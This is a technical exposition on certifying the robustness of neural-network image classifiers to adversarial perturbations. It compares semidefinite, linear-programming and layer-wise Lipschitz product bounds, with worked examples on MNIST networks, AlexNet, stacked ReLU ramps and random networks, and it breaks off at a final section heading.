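Raghunathan and colleagues trained five MNIST networks, each with 500 hidden units. They trained the first normally, the second with a penalty on the Frobenius norm of the weights, and the third with a penalty on the spectral norm. They trained the fourth adversarially, using projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly takes a step to increase the loss and then brings any pixel that has changed too much back within the allowed range. For the fifth, they used the semidefinite bound as the penalty.

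The semidefinite bound was tighter than the spectral and Frobenius bounds on all five networks, but it showed useful robustness only for the network trained with it. It was also fairly tight for the network with the Frobenius penalty, but the PGD attack fooled that network on a large share of images, so there was little robustness to certify.

The network trained on the bound misclassified 4.2% of unaltered test images. At ε = 0.1, PGD raised its error to about 15%, and its certified error, which no attack of that size can exceed, was 35%. The networks trained with spectral and Frobenius penalties had errors above 35% under PGD alone.

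The true error of the network trained on the bound lies between these two figures. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, narrowed the range with a method that can determine exactly whether the network is robust on each image, given enough time. They found adversarial perturbations for 14.36% of the test images and proved robustness for all but 30.81%. On the remaining 16.45%, the solver reached its time limit of 20 minutes per image. The weight-based bound had already certified 372 of these unresolved images. Counting them as robust lowers the upper limit on the true error to about 27%, so at least 7 or 8 percentage points of the 35% certified error came from the looseness of the bound.

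### Two bounds that fail on each other's networks

At about the same time, Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, developed a bound based on linear programming. Their method calculates the range of inputs each hidden unit can receive when the image's pixels change by up to ε. If the range does not include zero, the unit stays on or off, and the method treats it exactly. Otherwise, the method replaces the bent graph of the ReLU with the triangle that encloses it over that range. For inputs between −1 and 1, the triangle lets the unit output as much as 0.5 when its input is 0, although the correct output is 0.

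The lowest possible score gap then becomes the solution of a linear program, with a separate program for each image and rival class. Wong and Kolter bound the solution with a calculation similar to one backward pass through the network. This bound uses the biases and the image, so it is not weight-based.

They also trained a network of the same size on the linear-programming bound and gave it to Raghunathan and colleagues. The table shows the attack error and the two certified errors for both networks at ε = 0.1.

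| Training | PGD error | Semidefinite bound | Linear-programming bound |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Linear-programming bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each bound certified most images on the network trained for it and almost none on the other network. The attack errors show no comparable difference in robustness.

In *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) attribute the failures to hidden units that can switch on or off within the allowed range, because the linear program loses accuracy at those units. For a typical image, 20% of the units could switch in the network trained on linear programs, compared with 75% in the network trained on the semidefinite bound. Tjeng and colleagues, who also kept every pixel between 0 and 1, found that about 60% of the units could switch in the network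 trained on the semidefinite bound.

The number of units that switch near an image does not affect the weight-based bound, because that bound allows every unit to take any slope. The bound is useful only if the weights keep the gradient small under every combination of slopes. Training on the linear-programming bound does not require this, because that bound covers only slopes that could occur near the training images.

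Wong and Kolter also reported a certified error of 5.8% at ε = 0.1 and compared it with the 35% from the semidefinite bound. But their figure came from a deeper convolutional network, so the comparison is between different networks as well as different bounds. On the smaller architecture, their certified error was lower than that of Raghunathan and colleagues, but their error on unaltered images was higher.

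### Robust networks with vacuous certificates

The adversarially trained network had a PGD error of about 11%, lower than that of the network trained on the semidefinite bound. But its semidefinite certificate was vacuous, so the network might still have had weaknesses that PGD missed.

Results for a similar network make this unlikely. Tjeng and colleagues examined an adversarially trained MNIST network with two hidden layers of 200 units. For every test image, they determined whether a perturbation within ε = 0.1 could make the network misclassify it. PGD had found such perturbations for 9.03% of the images, and the exact figure was 9.74%, so the attack had missed only 0.71% of the images. The network with one hidden layer was probably robust too, and its certificate failed because the bound was loose.

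Adversarial training penalises only errors that the attack finds close to the training images. A combination of hidden units that would produce a steep slope adds nothing to the training loss if it never occurs near those images. The weight-based bound still includes that combination and applies the resulting constant to every image.

### How loose the relaxation can be

Part of the looseness could also come from replacing signs with unit vectors. Grothendieck's inequality, a result from functional analysis published in 1956, limits this loss. For any matrix A, it states that

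max Σ_i Σ_j A_ij (p_i · q_j) ≤ K_G · max Σ_i Σ_j A_ij σ_i τ_j,

where p_i and q_j are unit vectors and σ_i and τ_j are signs. The same constant K_G works for matrices of every size. Its exact value is unknown, but it is less than 1.783.

Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, applied the inequality to networks with one hidden layer. The hidden slopes are 0 or 1 rather than −1 or 1, which is why the constant 1 appears in y. Wang and colleagues replace this constant with another sign. This leaves the maximum unchanged, because if the extra sign is −1 we can reverse all the signs without changing any product. The problem then has exactly the form that the inequality covers, which gives

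L ≤ L_SDP ≤ K_G · L < 1.783 · L.

They also proved that their program has the same value as Raghunathan and colleagues' program. The guarantee holds for any weights and any number of pixels or hidden units. A radius from the semidefinite program is therefore always more than 56% of the radius we would get by checking every activation pattern.

The loss was much smaller on the MNIST networks that Wang and colleagues could check exactly. With 16 hidden units, the semidefinite program gave a constant of 185.2, and the exact maximum over all activation patterns was 175.2. With 256 units, an exact search was impossible, and the program gave 425.0. The steepest gradient at 200,000 random inputs was 307.0, so the true constant is at least that large and the program's constant was at most 38% too large.

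Their Euclidean results also help measure how much converting between norms loosens a bound. For 256 hidden units, the semidefinite program gave a Euclidean constant of 18.59. Multiplying by 28 converts this to a per-pixel bound of 520.5, which is 22% above the direct per-pixel bound, assuming that both results describe the same network. The Euclidean product bound was 35.72, which converts to about 1,000. On this network, then, multiplying the layer norms loosened the bound more than converting between norms did. The conversion may loosen the bound more on networks trained to resist per-pixel changes, because penalising the sum of the gradient's absolute entries can concentrate the gradient on fewer pixels.

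### Activation patterns that do not occur near the input

Grothendieck's inequality limits how far the relaxation can exceed the maximum over all activation patterns, but not how far this maximum can exceed the slopes that inputs actually produce.

Suppose three hidden units receive the same number x with weight 1 and bias 0, and their output weights are 1, 100 and −100. The units always switch on together, so the slope of the gap is either 0 or 1. But the maximum over all on/off patterns is 101, reached when the first two units are on and the third is off. The semidefinite program also gives exactly 101, so none of the overestimate comes from the relaxation. Replacing 100 with a larger number makes the overestimate as large as we like.

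Suppose the third unit's bias is changed to −0.01. For x between 0 and 0.01, the first two units are then on and the third is off, so the slope is 101. The two networks have the same weights, so a weight-based bound must use the same constant for both, and that constant must be at least 101.

The same reasoning applies to every ReLU network with one hidden layer. A large positive bias keeps a unit on around a chosen input, and a large negative bias keeps it off, so some choice of biases produces any given pattern of on and off units around that input. The maximum over all patterns is therefore the smallest constant that is valid for every choice of biases. The semidefinite program comes within a factor of 1.783 of this maximum, so a bound that uses only the weights and the margin can improve on it by at most that factor.

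A pattern that occurs only far from the image can cause just as much loss, as the ramp in the previous section showed.

In trained networks with one hidden layer, steep slopes far from the image are probably a larger problem than impossible patterns and the relaxation. Those two together raised the constant by at most 38% in Wang and colleagues' network with 256 units. That network was trained in the ordinary way, however, and their effect could be larger in networks trained for robustness.

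In their later paper, Raghunathan and colleagues tested a different semidefinite program that uses the biases and the range of inputs around each image. On 1,000 test images, it reduced the certified error from 93% to 20% for the network trained on linear programs, and from 35% to 20% for the network trained on the weight-based bound. The method requires solving a new program for every image, which took about 25 minutes on average.

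## Two hidden layers and the rule for any depth

With one hidden layer, finding the maximum over activation patterns is a quadratic problem. It is hard to solve exactly, but a semidefinite program can bound the maximum to within a constant factor. The problem is no longer quadratic when there is a second hidden layer.

### A gradient with two activation patterns

Let W₁, W₂ and W₃ be the three weight matrices of a network with two hidden layers. At an input y, put the slopes of the first hidden layer's units on the diagonal of a matrix S₁, and those of the second hidden layer's units on the diagonal of S₂. By the chain rule, the slopes of all the scores with respect to all the input values form the matrix

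J(y) = W₃ S₂ W₂ S₁ W₁.

The gap between the predicted class c and a rival j depends on the difference between two rows of W₃, which we again call v. Its gradient is

∇g(y) = Σ_q Σ_r v_q s_q (W₂)_qr s_r u_r,

where q runs over the units of the second hidden layer, r runs over those of the first, and u_r is row r of W₁. Each term describes a path from the input through unit r and then unit q to the score gap. With ReLU units, a path contributes only when both of its units are on.

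A weight-based bound still has to cover every combination of slopes. With one layer's slopes fixed, the norm of the gradient is a convex function of the other layer's slopes, so the maximum again occurs where every slope is 0 or 1. Two layers of 1,024 units have 2^2048 such patterns, a number with 617 digits.

A second hidden layer also raises the degree of the problem, which is the harder change to handle. With one hidden layer, each entry of the gradient is a weighted sum of slopes, so its squared Euclidean length contains products of two slopes. With two hidden layers, each entry contains products of two slopes, so the squared length contains products of four. Under the per-pixel norm, the quantity to maximise multiplies each gradient entry by a pixel movement t_i, which gives products of three variables.

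The semidefinite program of Raghunathan and colleagues has one matrix entry for each product of two variables, but none for products of three or four. We could make the problem quadratic again by treating each product s_q s_r as a new variable. For two layers of 1,024 units, this would add about a million variables, and the matrix of their pairwise products would have about 10^12 entries.

### Pairs of paths

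The number of paths is also a problem for Hein and Andriushchenko's local bound. Their formula squares the gradient and bounds the contribution of each pair of hidden units. One layer of 1,024 units has about 10^6 pairs. Adding a second layer of the same width means pairing paths instead of units, and about 10^6 paths make about 10^12 pairs. Grouping paths that have the same sign and share a unit avoids adding these terms one at a time, but the total can still be far too large.

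The ramp h(x) = relu(x) − relu(x − 1) shows why. It rises from 0 to 1 and then stays level, and it leaves every number between 0 and 1 unchanged. Feeding its output into a second copy therefore changes nothing: h(h(x)) = h(x). The network

g(x) = h(h(x)) − 0.5

has two hidden layers of two units, but it computes the same gap as the single ramp. At x = 3, where the margin is 0.5, the pairwise formula certified every radius below 2 on the single ramp.

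With two hidden layers, the formula also requires a range for the input of each unit in the second layer. At x = 3, these inputs are 1 and 0. If x moves by up to R, the outputs of the first layer move by a Euclidean distance of at most √2 R, and each input to the second layer moves by at most 2R. For R below 0.5, the unit with input 1 stays on, but the unit with input 0 might be on or off.

There are four paths, which form 16 ordered pairs. Eight pairs reinforce each other, and the formula counts them all in full. The other eight cancel, but the formula counts only two of them because the other six involve the undetermined unit. The bound on the slope is therefore √(8 − 2), or about 2.45, and the certified radius is 0.5/2.45, or about 0.20. The true slope is still zero everywhere within a distance of 2, but adding one redundant layer has cut the certified radius to a tenth of what it was.

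### One constant per layer

Szegedy and colleagues had already taken a simpler route in 2013. They gave each layer its own Lipschitz constant and did not follow activation patterns from one layer to the next. If an input moves by δ, the output of the first layer moves by at most L₁‖δ‖. That movement is the perturbation that reaches the second layer, whose output moves by at most L₂L₁‖δ‖. After K layers,

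‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ L_K ⋯ L₂ L₁ ‖δ‖.

For a ReLU network with two hidden layers, the certified radius against class j is then

g_j(x) / (‖w_c − w_j‖ ‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖).

Each additional hidden layer multiplies the denominator by one more spectral norm. If we use a single constant for the whole list of scores, the radius is the margin divided by the product of √2 and all the layers' spectral norms. The calculation needs only the largest singular value of each matrix, rather than a search through 2^2048 patterns.

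The proof, as written in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (Avant and Morgansen, 2021), shows where the rule can lose accuracy. It divides the distance between two outputs by the distance between their inputs and expresses this ratio as a product of ratios, one for each layer. The largest value of the product cannot exceed the product of the layers' largest values, and the two are equal only if the same pair of inputs brings every layer's ratio as close as possible to its largest value.

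The proof works for any layers that have Lipschitz constants, and in any norm. To apply it to a network, we need a constant for each kind of layer it contains.

### Dense, convolutional and normalisation layers

In a dense layer, every unit receives every output of the previous layer. The layer's Lipschitz constant is at most the spectral norm of its weight matrix, because the ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs.

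A convolutional layer slides small filters over an image and applies the same weights at each position. Its input and output consist of several channels, each a grid of numbers. The layer is still a matrix followed by a ReLU, but with 64 channels in and 64 out on a 32 × 32 grid, the matrix has 65,536 rows and as many columns, or about 4.3 billion entries.

Szegedy and colleagues avoid building this matrix by using the Fourier transform, which rewrites each channel as a sum of waves. If the filters move one position at a time, a convolution changes the strength and phase of each wave but doesn't turn one frequency into another. At each frequency, the layer therefore acts as a small matrix, 64 × 64 in this example. The layer's norm is the largest spectral norm among these 1,024 matrices.

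Some layers move their filters more than one position at a time, and the step size is called the stride. With stride Δ, the output keeps only every Δ-th position in each direction, so groups of Δ² input frequencies become indistinguishable in the output. The matrix for each group then has Δ² times as many columns.

A convolution's norm can be larger than the Euclidean length of its filter. The one-dimensional filter (1, −1), for example, has length √2 and subtracts each number from its neighbour. It turns the repeating signal 1, −1, 1, −1 into numbers of size 2 with alternating signs, which doubles the signal's length. The convolution's norm is 2, larger than √2 because each input number contributes to two outputs.

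Contrast normalisation divides a list of numbers by a measure of its overall size:

φ(x) = x / (ε + ‖x‖²)^γ.

For γ between 0.5 and 1, Szegedy and colleagues give the constant ε^(−γ). The layer stretches differences most near x = 0, where it divides by almost exactly ε^γ. If γ is 0.5, ε = 1 gives a constant of 1, but ε = 0.0001 gives 100. The designer chooses γ and ε, so this factor does not appear in the trained weights.

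### Max-pooling and overlapping windows

A max-pooling layer replaces each window of units with the largest value in it. Szegedy and colleagues give it a Lipschitz constant of 1, reasoning that each output copies one input and the layer discards the rest. That argument fails if windows overlap, because two outputs can then copy the same input.

For example, suppose the five inputs are 0, 0, t, 0, 0, and one window covers the first three while another covers the last three. Both outputs equal t. Raising t by 1 moves the input by a distance of 1 and the output by √2.

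*Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) gives the general rule that if no input belongs to more than m windows, the constant is m^(1/p) in the p-norm, or √m in the Euclidean norm. In the per-pixel norm it is 1 even when windows overlap, because copying a change does not make the largest change larger. Avant and Morgansen derive the same Euclidean constant and remark that other work sometimes overlooks it. When the window is as wide as the stride, which is a common design, the windows don't overlap and the constant is 1, as *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (2024) points out.

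In AlexNet, the image classifier to which Szegedy and colleagues applied their rule, the pooling windows overlap. They are three units wide and three high, and sit two units apart. An input can belong to two windows along each axis, and so to four on the grid. (*Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* mentions 5 or 9 as typical counts; 9 would require windows of this size to be only one unit apart.) The correct Euclidean constant for each pooling layer is therefore √4 = 2, and AlexNet's three pooling layers together contribute a factor of up to 8.

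### The eight norms of AlexNet

AlexNet sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. It has five convolutional layers followed by three dense layers, the last of which produces the scores, so it has seven hidden layers with weights. Szegedy and colleagues published an upper bound on the norm of each of the eight. Multiplying them in order gives the last column:

| Layer | Bound on the norm | Product so far |
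|---|---:|---:|
| Convolution 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Convolution 2 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Convolution 3 | 7 | 192.5 |
| Convolution 4 | 7.5 | 1,444 |
| Convolution 5 | 11 | 15,881 |
| Dense 1 | 3.12 | 49,550 |
| Dense 2 | 4 | 198,198 |
| Dense 3 | 4 | 792,792 |

None of these numbers is large. Their geometric mean is about 5.5, but eight such factors multiply to 7.9 × 10^5. For an image with a margin of 10, the certified Euclidean radius is

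10 / (√2 × 792,792) ≈ 9 × 10^-6.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they do in the attacks of Szegedy and colleagues, one grey level of one pixel is about 0.0039. The certified radius is about 440 times smaller, so it covers no stored image other than the original. The margin would have to be about 4,400 for the bound to cover a change of one grey level in a single colour value.

The pixel scale matters because the first layer's norm depends on it. If the weights used to compute the table are for pixel values from 0 to 255, one grey level has size 1, and the certified radius is about nine millionths of a grey level.

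The calculation also overstates the radius, because the product covers only the layers with weights. Including the factor of 8 for overlapping pooling windows lowers the radius to about 1.1 × 10^-6. The table also omits the constants of AlexNet's normalisation layers. A valid certificate would have to include both the pooling factor and these constants.

This radius is far smaller than the distortions found by attacking the same kind of network. Over 64 images, Szegedy and colleagues changed AlexNet's decision with an average distortion of 0.006508. If this is a root mean square over all colour values, as in their MNIST experiments, then for an image of 224 × 224 pixels and three colours it corresponds to a Euclidean distance of about 2.5, roughly 280,000 times the radius certified for a margin of 10. The attack may account for some of the gap, because the examples shown were all pushed into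 one class, "ostrich", and the boundary of another class may be nearer. But even an attack that succeeded at a hundredth of that distance would leave a factor of nearly 3,000.

The evidence that AlexNet is fragile comes from Szegedy and colleagues' attack, which found perturbations too small to see. They caution that the large product does not prove fragility.

They inferred from the first layer's norm of 2.75 that instability can appear as early as the first convolutional layer. A single layer's norm is weak evidence for this, because it can change without changing the network's scores. In a ReLU network without normalisation layers, we can divide the first layer's weights and biases by 2.75 and multiply the second layer's weights by 2.75. The scores stay exactly the same, but the first layer now has norm 1. Such rescaling preserves only the product of the layers' norms.

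The geometric mean of AlexNet's eight norms would have to fall from 5.5 to about 2.5 to certify one grey level at a margin of 10, and to about 1.14 for the certified radius to reach the attack distance. Shrinking the weights alone would not achieve this, because the margin would shrink too. Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising each layer's bound during training instead, so that the network has to learn large margins with small norms.

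### Smaller deep networks

The product bound can become trivial even in networks smaller than AlexNet. Avant and Morgansen used the global product to compute certified radii of 5.1 × 10^-4 for an MNIST network and 3.9 × 10^-4 for a CIFAR-10 network. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, both radii are smaller than one grey level.

A local version of the product raised the MNIST radius by a factor of about 100, to 5.2 × 10^-2, and the CIFAR-10 radius by a factor of about 11, to 4.2 × 10^-3. In a single pixel, the MNIST radius now covers 13 grey levels, while the CIFAR-10 radius barely covers one.

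The local version bounds how far each layer's values can move when the input stays within a given ball. A unit that stays off everywhere in the ball contributes nothing. A unit that is off at the image but can turn on within the ball contributes less than its full slope. For example, if its input is −3 at the image and can rise to at most 1, its output rises by at most 1 while its input rises by 4, so its constant is 1/4. These constants apply to comparisons between the image at the ball's centre and any other input in the ball, which are the only comparisons a certificate requires.

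The method still multiplies one constant per layer, but each layer's constant must hold over a larger ball than the one before. If inputs within ε of the image produce first-layer outputs within εL₁ of the original output, the second layer's constant must hold over a ball of radius εL₁. Fewer units are certain to stay off in a larger ball.

A local constant can also differ from one image to another. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) estimated local constants for AlexNet on 500 ImageNet images and concluded that the network behaves differently even for images of the same class.

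### Working backwards from the output

In *Lower bounds on the robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Peck, Roels and colleagues (2017) derived a lower bound on how large a perturbation must be to change the network's decision, rather than bounding how much a given perturbation can grow. They gave a bound for each common type of layer and a way to pass the estimate back through the network to the input.

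Spectral norms alone can illustrate this kind of backward calculation. Suppose the gap to a rival class is 10 and the two rows of the output matrix differ by a vector of length 2. To close the gap, the outputs of the last hidden layer must move by at least 10/2 = 5. If that layer is dense with norm 4, its inputs must move by at least 5/4 = 1.25. If the layer before it is a pooling layer with constant 2, the inputs to the pooling layer must move by at least 1.25/2 = 0.625. If a convolutional layer with norm 2.5 comes before that, the image must change by at least 0.625/2.5 = 0.25. Repeating this for every rival class and taking the smallest result gives a certified radius.

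In this version, the backward calculation gives the same answer as the product bound, 10/(2 × 4 × 2 × 2.5) = 0.25. Working backwards can improve the result only if some step uses information beyond the layer's global constant, such as how the layer behaves at the particular image.

The calculation requires the weights, the image and the architecture. The image determines the score gaps, and the architecture determines details such as how pooling windows overlap. According to Peck and colleagues, the computation needed for each image grows at most linearly with the number of the network's parameters and hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not adjust. This makes it practical to compute the bounds for large networks and whole test sets.

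In attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, no adversarial perturbation was smaller than its bound. This is a useful check because a smaller perturbation would have exposed an error in a proof or a program. It does not show that the bounds are tight, since a bound of zero would also pass.

The results on tightness were poor. A reviewer of *Lower bounds on the robustness to adversarial perturbations* for the 2017 NIPS conference observed that the attacks needed perturbations several orders of magnitude larger than the bounds. The attack was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step and changes every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction increases the loss. The reviewer said that loose bounds for the layers or an inefficient attack could explain the gap, and asked for tests with stronger attacks.

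Loose bounds are probably the main cause of the gap, which is several orders of magnitude. The two attacks that Weng and colleagues compared differed by a factor of only about three. FGSM is cruder and might do worse, but it would have to be hundreds or thousands of times less efficient than the best attack to explain the gap.

Peck and colleagues also took their experiments to suggest that very small adversarial perturbations may occur on natural images. Only small perturbations that change the network's decision would be evidence for this, not the small bounds.

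### Stacking the ramp

We can add ramp layers without changing the function, which isolates the effect of multiplication. Stacking k copies of h and subtracting 0.5 gives the same function as a single ramp minus 0.5, so the margin at x = 3 stays at 0.5 and the minimum adversarial distance stays at 2.5.

As in the single ramp, the first weight matrix and the output weights each have norm √2. Between two copies of the ramp, the network subtracts one unit's output from the other's and sends the result to both units of the next layer. Both rows of the matrix that does this are (1, −1), so its norm is 2. A stack of k ramps has k − 1 such matrices, so the product bound is √2 × 2^(k−1) × √2 = 2^k.

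| Hidden layers | Product bound | Certified radius at x = 3 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.0005 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.0000005 |

With ten layers, the certified radius is about one five-thousandth of the true distance.

The weights contain enough information to avoid this decline. If u and w are the slopes of the two units in one copy of the ramp, that copy multiplies the gradient by u − w, which can only be −1, 0 or 1. The largest gradient magnitude over all activation patterns is therefore 1, which certifies a radius of 0.5 at every depth. The product bound certifies half that radius with one layer, and the radius halves again with each added layer, because the bound takes the worst case of each matrix separately.

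Adding layers does not always shrink the certified radius. For example, the output of the single ramp can pass through nine more layers, each with one ReLU unit of weight 1 and no bias. The ramp's output is never negative, so these units leave it unchanged. Each added matrix has norm 1, so the product bound stays at 2 and the certified radius stays at 0.25 with ten hidden layers.

This is a problem if lower bounds are used to decide which of several classifiers is the most robust, as Peck and colleagues proposed. The ten stacked ramps and the ramp with nine pass-through layers have the same depth and make the same decision at every input, but the product bound is 512 times as large for one as for the other.

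## Where the product bound loses accuracy

A stack of ten ramps has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a product bound of 1,024. In a ReLU network, a gap like this can arise because successive layers stretch different directions, because many hidden units are off, or because the weights going into and out of a unit are poorly scaled relative to each other. The gap from each cause can multiply as layers are added.

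### Layers that stretch different directions

Suppose a matrix B acts on the output of a matrix A, with no ReLU between them. The product bound for the pair is ‖B‖ ‖A‖. The true norm ‖BA‖ equals this bound only if A maps the input it stretches most to the direction that B stretches most.

The loss has a simple formula for rank-one matrices, which use a single input direction and a single output direction. Write A = a p qᵀ and B = b r sᵀ, where a and b are positive numbers and p, q, r and s are vectors of length 1. Then

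BA = ab (s · p) r qᵀ, so ‖BA‖ = ab |cos θ|,

where θ is the angle between p, the output direction of A, and s, the input direction of B. The product bound is ab, so it is too large by a factor of 1/|cos θ|.

In n dimensions, the squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so each one averages 1/n. The cosine of the angle between two random directions therefore has a typical size of 1/√n, which is 1/32 for n = 1,024. Ten random rank-one matrices in a row have nine junctions, so the product bound for the chain is too large by a factor of about 32⁹, or 3.5 × 10¹³.

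The product bound loses less accuracy when a matrix has more than one nonzero singular value. Let A and B both have singular values 3 and 1, so that the product bound is 9. If the strongest directions line up, BA has norm 9. At an angle of 45 degrees the norm is 6.95. At 90 degrees the rank-one formula would give zero, but here the norm is 3, because B multiplies A's strongest output by its smaller singular value, 1.

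Matrices that stretch every direction equally cannot be misaligned. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) compares orthogonal matrices, which have this property, with random Gaussian matrices in networks without activation functions. A product of orthogonal matrices is itself orthogonal, so all its singular values are 1 and the product bound is exact. In a product of random Gaussian matrices, most singular values become vanishingly small while a few become very large.

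When there are ReLUs between the weight matrices, the norm of the matrices' product can be too small to be a valid bound, so we can't use it to avoid the loss. The ramp has U = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1), so its matrices multiply to zero, but its slope is 1 wherever only the first unit is on, because the second unit is not there to cancel the first.

Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023) proved in *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* that this error has no limit. For any C, even a ReLU network with two inputs, three hidden units and random weights has, with positive probability, a Lipschitz constant more than C times that of the same network without its ReLUs. Removing the ReLUs from a network with one hidden layer can at most double its Lipschitz constant. With two hidden layers there is no such limit, because the ReLUs can make the output constant.

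A valid correction for misalignment must therefore allow for the ReLU slopes between the matrices, as Scaman and Virmaux's SeqLip method does.

### Units that are off, and patterns that never occur

The product bound treats every ReLU as if its slope were 1. A unit that is off has slope 0, which effectively removes one row from its own weight matrix and one column from the next, and removing rows or columns never raises a matrix's norm. For example, if n units all receive the same input with weight 1, their weight matrix has norm √n. If only k of them are on, the norm of the active part is √k, so the bound is too large by a factor of √(n/k).

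Searching over activation patterns corrects for units that are off, but it may include patterns that no input produces. The simplest case is the pair

relu(x) − relu(−x) = x.

One unit is on for positive x and the other for negative x, so the slope is always 1. If both could be on together, the slope would be 2. The maximum over all patterns is therefore 2, the same as the product bound.

Stacking k copies of this pair still gives the function x, with slope 1. The maximum over patterns is 2^k, because the search includes patterns with both units on in every layer. For ten layers, this is 1,024, which again equals the product bound. On the stacked ramps, the same search gave the exact answer at every depth.

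As with one hidden layer, no method that ignores the biases can give a tighter bound. If we give every hidden unit a bias of 1, both units in each pair are active when x is near zero, and relu(x + 1) − relu(−x + 1) equals 2x for x between −1 and 1. Ten such layers together have a slope of 1,024 near x = 0.

Geuchen and colleagues give an example with two inputs and no biases:

g(x) = −relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁) + relu(2x₁ − x₂).

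The first two terms always add up to x₂ − x₁. The gradient is therefore (−1, 1) when the last unit is off and (1, 0) when it is on, and the true Lipschitz constant is √2. The methods give these values:

| Method | Constant |
|---|---:|
| Product bound | 5.13 |
| Maximum over all on/off patterns | 2.83 |
| Chain rule at every input, with slope 0 at the kinks | 2.24 |
| True Lipschitz constant | 1.41 |

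The value 2.83 comes from turning on the first two units together, which no input can do. The value 2.24 comes from the line x₁ = x₂, where both units receive zero. If we set their slopes to 0 there, the chain rule gives (2, −1), which is not the function's gradient on either side of the line. Even a search limited to patterns that inputs produce can therefore overestimate the constant, unless it excludes patterns that occur only at kinks.

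### Changing a unit's scale

A ReLU satisfies relu(tz) = t · relu(z) for every positive t. We can therefore multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10, divide its outgoing weights by 10, and leave the network's function unchanged.

The product bound does change. On the single ramp, scaling the first unit by t turns U into (t, 1) and v into (1/t, −1). The bound becomes

√(t² + 1) · √(1/t² + 1) = t + 1/t.

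The bound is 2 for t = 1 and 10.1 for t = 10. The certified radius at x = 3 falls from 0.25 to about 0.05, even though the margin, the decision boundary and every output stay the same. The bound grows without limit as t increases.

Scaling the first unit of every layer in a stack of k ramps by a factor of t gives a product bound of (t + 1/t)^k. With t = 10 and ten layers, scaling raises the bound from 1,024 to about 1.1 × 10¹⁰, although the slope of the stack still never exceeds 1.

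Multiplying a whole layer by one number and dividing the next layer by it, as in the AlexNet example, leaves the product bound unchanged. Scaling individual units in the same way changes the bound, because the spectral norm depends on how the weights are distributed among the units, so two networks that compute the same function can have different bounds.

The maximum over activation patterns does not have this problem, because it depends on the products of weights along each path from input to output, and a factor of 10 on the way into a unit cancels the factor of 1/10 on the way out. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) uses a path-based description of the network to bound a related quantity, how much the output changes when the weights change. It points out that a bound based on ordinary norms of the weights can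 be arbitrarily pessimistic, because rescaling changes the norms but not the function.

We could also choose the scales that minimize the product bound. For the ramp, the best choice is t = 1, but the bound is still twice the true constant because rescaling doesn't remove the losses from misalignment and inactive units.

### Ten random layers

A network with random weights shows how these losses grow even when the weights weren't chosen to make the bound fail. He initialisation, often used before training, draws each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. This keeps signals from growing or shrinking as they pass through the layers. Suppose each layer has n inputs and n units, with no biases.

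For a fixed input x, each unit receives a normally distributed number with variance 2‖x‖²/n. The ReLU sets it to zero half the time, so the unit's squared output averages ‖x‖²/n. Adding up the n units gives ‖x‖², so the layer preserves the squared length of its input on average.

For a large m × k matrix of independent normal entries with variance s², the spectral norm is close to s(√m + √k). Here that is

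√(2/n) · (√n + √n) = 2√2 ≈ 2.83.

The product bound for ten layers is (2√2)^10 = 32,768, but a typical signal has about the same norm after the tenth layer as it had before the first.

We can estimate how much of this comes from inactive units. At a given input, about half the units in each layer are active. In the first layer, the active part of the matrix has n/2 rows and n columns, and its norm is 1 + √2, or about 2.41. In later layers, half the columns can be removed too, because they correspond to inactive units in the previous layer, and this leaves an active part with norm 2. The product of the ten norms is 2.41 × 2⁹, or about 1,236, so inactive units account for a factor of about 27.

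Misalignment accounts for most of the rest. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, calculated the singular values of the complete gradient matrix

J = S_L W_L ⋯ S_1 W_1

for very wide random networks, where S_l holds the ReLU slopes of layer l on its diagonal. With weights of variance 2/n, the square of the largest singular value is about 2eL for large L, where e is 2.718. For ten layers, J can therefore stretch a small perturbation by at most √54.4, or about 7.4.

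| Hidden layers | Product bound | Product of active parts | Largest stretch at one input |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 181 | 39 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 32,768 | 1,236 | 7.4 |
| 20 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁶ | 10.4 |

The product bound grows exponentially with depth, while the largest stretch grows only as the square root of depth. At ten layers the bound is about 4,400 times too large for a typical input. Inactive units account for a factor of 27 and misalignment for a factor of 168, though the split depends slightly on the order of the calculation. If misalignment is calculated first, with all units on, the formula of Pennington and colleagues for networks without activation functions gives a largest stretch of 171. Misalignment then accounts for a factor of 192 and inactive units for a factor of 23.

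Unit rescaling probably adds little here, since all the units in a wide random layer have incoming and outgoing weights of similar total size.

Much of the loss occurs because the weights are drawn independently. If each matrix is instead √2 times a random orthogonal matrix, it still preserves the average squared length of a signal after the ReLU, but its spectral norm is only √2. The product bound for ten layers is then 32, a thousandth of the value for Gaussian weights. The equations of Pennington and colleagues give a largest stretch of about 5.1, so the bound is about six times too large. Some loss remains because the ReLUs turn off different units in each layer, so a signal that passes through one layer at full length may be shortened in the next.

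### The Lipschitz constant of a random network

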